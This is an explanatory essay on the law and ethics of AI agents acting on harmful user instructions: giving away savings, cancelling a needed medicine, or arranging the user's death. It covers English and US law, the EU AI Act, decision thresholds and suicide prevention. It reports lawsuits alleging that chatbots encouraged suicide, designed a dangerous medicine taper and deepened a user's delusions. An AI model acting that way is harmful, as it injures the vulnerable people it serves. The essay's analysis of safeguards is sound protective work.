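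An AI agent is not a person in law and cannot commit this offence, but a company can. A prosecutor would find intention the hardest part to prove. If a developer's general-purpose agent wrongly helps a suicidal user to die, the developer was probably careless and did not intend to help. Juries in English murder cases may infer intention when a defendant knew that a death was virtually certain. A developer with many millions of users might be almost certain that its agent will eventually help somebody to die, but treating that forecast as intention in a particular case would extend the rule a long way.

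A consent check could make the developer's legal position worse. If a company designed an agent to interview users who want to die, confirm that their consent is valid, and then make the arrangements, its design documents would show that it meant to help them die. The better the procedure worked, the harder it would be for the company to argue that the help was accidental.

Even booking a trip can count as assisting a suicide. Debbie Purdy, who had multiple sclerosis, wanted to know whether her husband would be prosecuted if he helped her travel to Switzerland for an assisted death. In 2009 the House of Lords ordered the Director of Public Prosecutions to publish the factors used to decide whether to prosecute in such cases. The resulting policy lists a "voluntary, clear, settled and informed decision" by the person who died as a reason not to prosecute. Consent therefore makes prosecution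 less likely, but it doesn't make the help legal. The policy's reasons to prosecute include being paid and helping several people who did not know each other. Both would apply to a company that sold such a service.

The Online Safety Act 2023 created a similar offence of encouraging or assisting serious self-harm. As first enacted, the offence covered only communications, so it applied more readily to a chatbot's messages than to an agent's orders and transfers.

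American states differ in how their laws treat encouraging or assisting suicide. Minnesota's Supreme Court held in 2014 that the state could punish someone for assisting a suicide but not for merely advising or encouraging one, because the Constitution protects that speech. A developer whose agent carries out transactions would find it harder to use free speech as a defense than one whose chatbot only gives information.

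### The limits of consent as a defence

English courts accept consent as a defence to minor injuries, and to more serious ones in recognised activities such as surgery and sport, but never to murder. In *R v Brown* (1993), the House of Lords refused to extend the defence to consenting adults who had injured each other for sexual pleasure. In *R v BM* (2018), the Court of Appeal rejected it for a body-modification practitioner with no medical training who had operated on willing customers. The judges held that consent could not excuse injuries that serious without a good reason recognised by law, so they did not need to find that any customer lacked capacity or was under pressure.

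Valid consent can matter more when a court decides whether one person caused another's death. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords held that a man who supplied a drug was not guilty of manslaughter, because the adult who died had freely chosen to take it. That reasoning would not protect a supplier whose customer was deceived or lacked capacity. It also would not protect someone charged with the offence under the Suicide Act, which does not require that the helper caused a death.

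A gift of money is normally lawful if the giver validly consents, but accepting one can be theft if the recipient is dishonest, even when the gift is valid in civil law. The House of Lords ruled this in *R v Hinks* (2000), when it upheld the theft conviction of a woman who had accepted about £60,000 from a man of limited intelligence. A psychiatrist thought the man was capable of deciding to give money away but unlikely to have made the decision alone, so an agent that checked only his capacity might have sent the money.

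The table gives the broad position in England for the three instructions.

| Instruction | If the user validly consents | If the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Give away all savings | Usually lawful, though a dishonest recipient may commit theft | A court may reverse the gift, and the developer may face a claim for negligence |
| Cancel a needed medicine | Usually lawful, because a competent adult can refuse treatment | The developer may face a claim for negligence |
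| Arrange the user's death | Intentional assistance is still a crime | Intentional assistance is a crime, and a more serious charge is possible |

Even a perfect consent check could therefore not make an agent's help with the third instruction lawful in England.

### The EU AI Act and American state laws

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's aim or its effect, so a regulator does not have to prove that the developer intended it. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

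An agent that simply obeys a disabled user who wants to give away her savings is probably not exploiting her disability, even if the gift ruins her. The case against the developer would be stronger if the agent had encouraged the idea for weeks because its training rewarded it for keeping her engaged. Someone in a short crisis after a divorce might not belong to any group the ban protects. The ban therefore covers some of the ways an agent can influence a user, but it does not require an agent to check consent.

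New York and California have laws that address suicide risk among users of AI companions. New York's, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include such referrals. The California law also requires operators to publish the protocol and, from July 2027, to report each year on the referrals they make. Users injured by a violation of it can sue.

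Neither law requires an agent to hold a transaction. Both focus on systems that can form something like a relationship with the user, and California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The laws may therefore cover a general assistant that chats with its user every evening but probably not a plain shopping agent, even though both can cancel the same medicine.

Professional licensing laws could restrict the consent check. Since August 2025, Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and its definition of therapy includes diagnosing mental health problems. Asking a user what will happen to his rent is unlikely to count as therapy, but telling him he seems to be having a manic episode would be more likely to.

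### Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm

Courts may set clearer standards before legislators do. In one of the first wrongful-death cases over an AI chatbot, Megan Garcia sued its developer, Character.AI, and Google in 2024 after her teenage son's suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed in May 2025 and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case produced no verdict on what a careful developer should have done.

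On 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits, including one by a Lebanese father over the death of his 15-year-old son, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In October, Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, had announced three new suits alleging that negligence led to a 15-year-old's death and to mental health harms. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who blames ChatGPT's design for her daughter's death. These are allegations, and a chatbot's part in a suicide is hard to separate from everything else in a person's life.

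Two of the suits describe situations that an agent could face when given instructions. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died in 2026 allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. If this is true, she may have agreed to the schedule without adequately understanding the danger. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that a lack of safeguards let the chatbot deepen his delusions and encourage him to attempt suicide. His claim raises the question of capacity, since he had shared those delusions with the chatbot.

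All of these suits concern what a chatbot wrote. If an agent had cancelled the epilepsy medicine itself, the parents would have had a shorter chain of causation to prove, because no later act by their daughter would have come between the cancellation and the missing medicine. In California, a law in force since January 2026 would stop the developer from arguing in its defence that the agent had acted on its own. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, and a record of a properly conducted consent check would be good evidence of that, much better than a record of a click on "yes".

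## Choosing whether to refuse, delay, hand over or act

English law forbids arranging a user's death, but it mostly leaves developers to decide what an agent should do after it checks whether the user consents to giving away their savings or cancelling a medicine. The agent can refuse the instruction, delay it, hand the decision to someone who can check more thoroughly, or act.

Acting is the only option that directly causes the harm, and the agent often cannot undo it. A refusal leaves the user's money or medicine untouched, but a housebound user may have no other way to carry out his decision. If he did consent, the agent has also overruled him about his own life. A delay has the same effects for a limited time. This may matter little to someone with decades to live, but it can use up most of the time a dying person has left.

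Handing a decision over to a pharmacist, solicitor or doctor helps only if the user reaches that person. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then turned down every suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot suggested help at first, but the average number of refusals after which it still did so ranged from 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 to 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

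How often a chatbot repeats its suggestion to seek outside help is, by itself, a poor measure of care. The Claude models rarely repeated the suggestion but asked in nearly every reply whether the user was safe, whereas the most persistent chatbots mostly repeated themselves. Chatbots asked what was stopping the user from seeking outside help in only 2% of the replies that urged it. An agent should ask, because it may be able to remove the obstacle, for example by finding a doctor with evening appointments.

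### A threshold for acting

A simple rule compares the harm of the two possible mistakes. Let H be the harm of a wrongful approval, B the harm of a wrongful refusal, and p the probability that the user validly consents. The expected harm is (1 − p) × H if the agent acts and p × B if it refuses. Acting therefore does less harm only when

p > H / (H + B)

If a wrongful approval is 99 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the agent should act only when it is more than 99% sure of valid consent. The table applies this threshold to the earlier example of 1,000 instructions, 300 of them without valid consent. The last column shows the total harm, counting each wrongful refusal as 1 and each wrongful approval as 99.

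| Arrangement | Approvals with valid consent | Meets the 99% threshold | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 94.9% | No | 3,110 |
| Second check that repeats the first one's errors | 94.9% | No | 3,110 |
| Two checks whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 | 97.3% | No | about 1,550 |
| Two independent checks, a third settles disagreements | 98.7% | No | about 900 |
| Two independent checks, both must approve | 99.3% | Yes | about 550 |
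| Refuse everyone | No approvals | Not applicable | 700 |

With these values, a developer with only one check would do less harm by refusing every instruction than by acting on the ones it approves. Acting does less harm than refusing every instruction only if two independent checks must both approve.

Using a third check to settle disagreements fails on average, but approvals are more reliable when the first two checks agree. In those cases, 99.3% of the approved instructions are valid, compared with about 97% when the third check decides. The agent could therefore act on the unanimous approvals and delay the rest.

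All of these values are hypothetical, and the answer depends on them. If a wrongful approval were 200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold would be 99.5% and even two independent checks would fall short of it. If it were nine times as bad, perhaps because the user could recover most of the money, the threshold would be 90% and one check would be enough. The mix of users matters too. If 600 of the 1,000 instructions lacked valid consent, only 97.7% of the approvals from two independent checks would be valid.

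### When the agent can ask first

The rule changes when an agent can ask a question before choosing. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) calculates when robots that take orders in ordinary language should act, ask or refuse. The robot gets a penalty of 20 points for carrying out an unsafe order and 4 for refusing a clear and safe one. Asking carries a penalty of 1 if the order is safe and 2 if it is not. If the robot could only act or refuse, it should act when it is more than 83% sure that the order is safe. Because it can also ask, it should act only above about 95% and refuse only below 40%. Being able to ask for a small penalty therefore makes both immediate action and outright refusal harder to justify, and so does being able to check consent with only a short delay.

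In tests with three small language models, Derner's system approved none of 142 unsafe orders. Derner describes the costs as a preference rather than an estimate, and so are H and B. A developer who chooses them makes a moral judgement and should publish it.

Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive a similar threshold for voice agents, and it rises as mistakes become more serious or harder to reverse. They assume that the user's answer settles the question, but it often doesn't when the question is about consent.

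A developer should calculate the threshold for acting in separate software instead of relying on the model's own caution. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models by telling them how accurate their predictions were likely to be and letting them act or hand the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini tended to act once the stated accuracy exceeded about 53%, while two other models would usually have handed over the decision even if their prediction was certain to be right. Telling one small model that an error was four times as bad as handing over the decision barely improved its choices unless it also reasoned first.

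Newer models can also struggle to recognise when not to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs ordinary tasks with slightly altered versions that an agent should not carry out. Latif and colleagues report that the best of 17 leading models handled both versions correctly only 59.5% of the time. For irreversible, high-stakes instructions, the benchmark counts a request for confirmation as correct, although confirmation alone does not establish valid consent.

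### Positions on acting after verification

Suppose a check works extremely well and the agent is 99.9% sure that the user consents. People still disagree about whether it should act.

Some people would never let an agent carry out a lethal or maiming instruction, whatever the check shows. *AI4People* quotes a British principle that "the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings" should never belong to AI. In January 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to the earlier assisted dying bill, published by UK Parliament, that would have barred AI from carrying out any function under the Act. Baroness Gerada objected that doctors could then not use computerised records or electronic prescriptions, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Falconer, who spoke for the bill, also thought the amendment too blunt but agreed that human beings must make the decisions. He said that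 doctors and panel members who failed in their duties could go to prison, and that it is hard to imagine imprisoning a machine. This argument rests on who can be punished, so it would hold even if software made fewer mistakes than doctors.

The threshold rule also supports a ban. If a user can take his request to a lawful service instead, he loses little when an agent refuses, so H may be thousands of times B. If H is 10,000 times B, no more than about one approval in 10,000 could be wrongful. To show this with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30,000 approvals, all known to be valid. Nobody could collect that evidence ethically, because every wrongful approval would kill someone.

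A ban also means there is no consent test that users could rehearse for, but the developer still has to define what the ban covers. A ban on maiming users, for example, should not stop an agent from confirming an amputation that a user's surgeon recommended.

Others would have the agent carry out any choice it has verified as informed and voluntary. The main remaining reason to refuse is that the choice is bad for the user, and refusing for that reason is hard paternalism. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on training models to follow a written specification, includes a principle that a model should make the risks clear and then respect the user's choice. Refusal can also prolong suffering. Lough's *A conflict of duties?* quotes the New Zealand politician David Seymour asking whether society should tell people that "you must suffer on". Parallel Parliament records Baroness Gerada telling the Lords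 that what matters is "capacity, choice and informed consent, not physical proximity", though she was defending video appointments with doctors.

This argument is persuasive when the user would lose their savings but weaker when they would die. A competent person's right to decide does not oblige any particular helper to act. A doctor, for example, can decline to assist without denying that the patient is competent. The principle in *SIGMA* also excludes help with "genuinely harmful conduct".

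As a compromise, the agent could inform and support the user but leave the act to a licensed procedure run by people. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* suggests something similar for agents with a fiduciary duty, which could refuse egregious acts but still provide information that might harm the user. Clinicians can examine the user and be held accountable, but they make mistakes too. Some places also have no lawful procedure, or too few people to run it. Baroness Berridge warned the Lords that a shortage of willing doctors could increase the temptation to use AI.

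The compromise seems right for instructions that would kill or maim the user, and it still allows a ban on the agent carrying them out itself. For instructions about the user's savings, there is usually no licensed procedure to take over, so an agent that never acted would be refusing. Carrying out a verified choice is therefore easier to defend in those cases.

### Objections to weighing the harms

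Many people think that rights should not be weighed in this way. A 99% threshold allows up to ten wrongful approvals in every thousand. BioEdge (2025) quotes Diane Coleman of the disability-rights group Not Dead Yet, who says that supporters of assisted suicide treat lives ended through abuse as "acceptable losses". A defender of liberty could object that the two independent checks wrongly refuse 252 people who validly consented, and that protecting somebody else is a poor reason to override them.

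Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) formalize this objection in *Proactive Service Agents*. They argue that permission must be a strict requirement, because otherwise a large enough benefit could make up for not having it. In their model, an agent first rules out every action it has no permission to take, then compares the benefits and drawbacks of the rest. Developers should use the same order for consent checks, so that an agent cannot accept weaker evidence of consent for a gift because the cause is very good.

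Developers who adopt a strict requirement still need to state what rate of wrongful approvals they will accept. Tang and colleagues themselves allow a small probability of severe harm. Nobody can verify valid consent with certainty, so any agent that ever acts will have some rate of wrongful approvals, whether or not its developer states one.

The rule is most troubling if H and B depend on the user's health. Suppose a developer assumes that death is a smaller loss to a severely disabled woman than to a healthy one, and so lowers H from 99 times B to nine times B. The threshold drops from 99% to 90%, so the agent needs less evidence of consent before helping the disabled woman die.

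Disability-rights campaigners make a similar objection to assisted dying itself. They argue that offering death to some people while trying to prevent the suicides of others is already a judgment about whose life is worth protecting. The US National Council on Disability describes a double standard in which non-disabled people who want to die are referred for mental health treatment, while disabled people who seek assisted suicide are not. Stainton (2025) reports in *Disability and Assisted Suicide* that a former UN special rapporteur on disability rights was "extremely concerned" after visiting Canada. In The Nation's *Can Americans Really Make a Free Choice About Dying?*, advocates ask how disabled people can choose freely when they are more than twice as likely as others to be poor.

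One reply is that denying disabled people a choice that others have, or presuming that they cannot mean what they say, would also be discriminatory. That is a good reason not to dismiss their requests, but it does not justify a lower standard of evidence. A developer should therefore set H according to the act, not the person requesting it. Feinberg, by contrast, thought that an old patient in terrible pain could meet a lower standard of voluntariness. Setting H this way also answers only part of the objection, because an agent that refers people to a service open only to the ill still helps to apply the law's distinction.

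### Suicide prevention and lawful assisted dying

Where assisted dying is lawful, an agent may have to respond to a user who is both suicidal and eligible. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Suicide prevention and assisted dying* (2026) describes work by researchers at King's College London and their collaborators on how much suicidal people and those eligible for assisted dying overlap. Clinicians use essentially the same tools to identify suicidal thoughts and a terminally ill person's wish to hasten death, and they first respond to both in the same way. The researchers conclude that legal assisted dying will always be in tension with suicide prevention, and that this can only be managed.

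Lough reviewed 129 articles and found that medical criteria do not meaningfully separate suicidal people from those who should be eligible for assisted dying. Both groups may want to escape suffering or regain control, and their prospects of relief are hard to predict. An agent therefore cannot infer from a diagnosis that a user's wish to die is settled. Legislators may still have other reasons to require an illness, such as limiting how many people could be approved by mistake.

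The International Association for Suicide Prevention (IASP, 2025) therefore states that everyone considering ending their life should have access to high-quality suicide prevention, whether or not they are eligible for assisted dying, and that nobody working in prevention should regard any group as "better off dead". An agent can follow this principle without taking a position on legalisation, but it should not assume that telling someone about assisted dying will prevent an unassisted suicide. Jones, in *Suicide Prevention*, published by a bioethics centre that opposes legalisation, says that no study has found a reduction in unassisted suicides compared with places where assisted dying is illegal. Many things affect suicide rates, so this is weak evidence that legalisation causes harm, but it does not support the hope that legalisation prevents suicides.

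In *Capacity, decisions to end one's own life*, Ruck Keene (2025) asks separately when a person can have the capacity to decide to end their life and what the state owes someone who has said they intend to. An agent should also treat these questions separately, because a user who has capacity may still need help.

If a man with advanced cancer tells his agent that he wants assisted dying, the agent should first find out whether he is in immediate danger, and then what he means. BMJ's *Assisted dying* (2025) cites a UK poll in which 43% of respondents thought the term involved providing lethal drugs. Most thought it meant withdrawing life-prolonging treatment or providing hospice-type care, so he may want something his doctors can already offer. The agent should also ask what has become unbearable and offer to contact his palliative care team.

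If the user lives somewhere with a lawful assisted dying service and asks about it, the agent can tell him that it exists and book an appointment with his doctor. It should not raise the subject first, and it should not write his request or answer the doctor's questions for him. It should offer the same support whether or not he applies. In Australia, where discussing assisted dying online may be an offence, the agent should leave the details to an in-person appointment. In England, it cannot help him arrange an assisted death, even abroad, but it can still help him get better care.

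### The three instructions worked through

Suppose a woman joining a religious order tells her agent to give the order all her savings, a man tells his agent to cancel a medicine because he read that it only eases symptoms, and another man tells his agent to arrange his death. The table shows how far the agent proceeds with each instruction.

| Step | Give away all savings | Cancel a needed medicine | Arrange the user's death |
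|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the harm | She would have nothing left | A hospital letter warns against stopping suddenly | The instruction states it, and the check stops here |
| Confirm identity and age | Passes | Passes | Not reached |
| Test capacity and information | Passes | Has capacity but does not know the danger, so the check stops here | Not reached |
| Look for pressure | Finds none | Not reached | Not reached |
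| Wait, then assess again | Same decision, and a second assessor agrees | Not reached | Not reached |
| Outcome | Act | Hand over to a pharmacist and continue deliveries | Refuse to arrange the death and hand over to crisis support |

The woman explains that the order will house and feed her. When the agent asks what would happen if she left, she says she would have no money and would have to stay with her sister, so she appreciates the risk. A second assessor, using only her payment history, finds that she has made small gifts to the order for six years. In a fresh session a month later, she makes the same decision for the same reasons.

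If the developer considers a wrongful transfer 50 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the threshold is about 98%. In the 1,000-instruction example, two independent approvals would meet it, but two with a correlation of 0.39 would not. The agent asks for a final confirmation and then sends the money. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), which proposes a way to track what a user has authorised, treats each confirmation as permission for one exact action, so she would have to confirm again if the order changed its bank account before the transfer.

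A man in a manic episode who gave the same instruction would fail the capacity test. The agent should delay transferring his money rather than refuse permanently, since he may regain capacity. It should offer to call the contact he named while well, and assess him again after the episode.

The agent should warn the man who wants to cancel his medicine about the danger, offer to call the pharmacist and leave the deliveries in place. It should not treat his reason for cancelling as permission to go ahead. *Authorization Closure Graph* likewise distinguishes answering a question about a cancellation from authorising it. If he understands the danger after talking to the pharmacist and still wants to stop, the agent can continue with the remaining steps and may eventually cancel the deliveries.

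He might instead insist that the manufacturer invented his illness. The agent should then refuse to cancel, because he still does not accept that the danger exists. Unneeded boxes do him little harm, so B is small and the threshold is very high. He can still ring the pharmacy himself.

The agent should plainly refuse the man who wants it to arrange his death, ask whether he is in immediate danger, and help him reach emergency or crisis services. It should not test his consent, because no result would change its decision and an interview might make him think that the right answers would persuade it. If he declines that help, the agent should ask what is putting him off and suggest another person he could talk to. It should also pause any related tasks he has given it, such as finding a new home for his dog, until someone has spoken to him.
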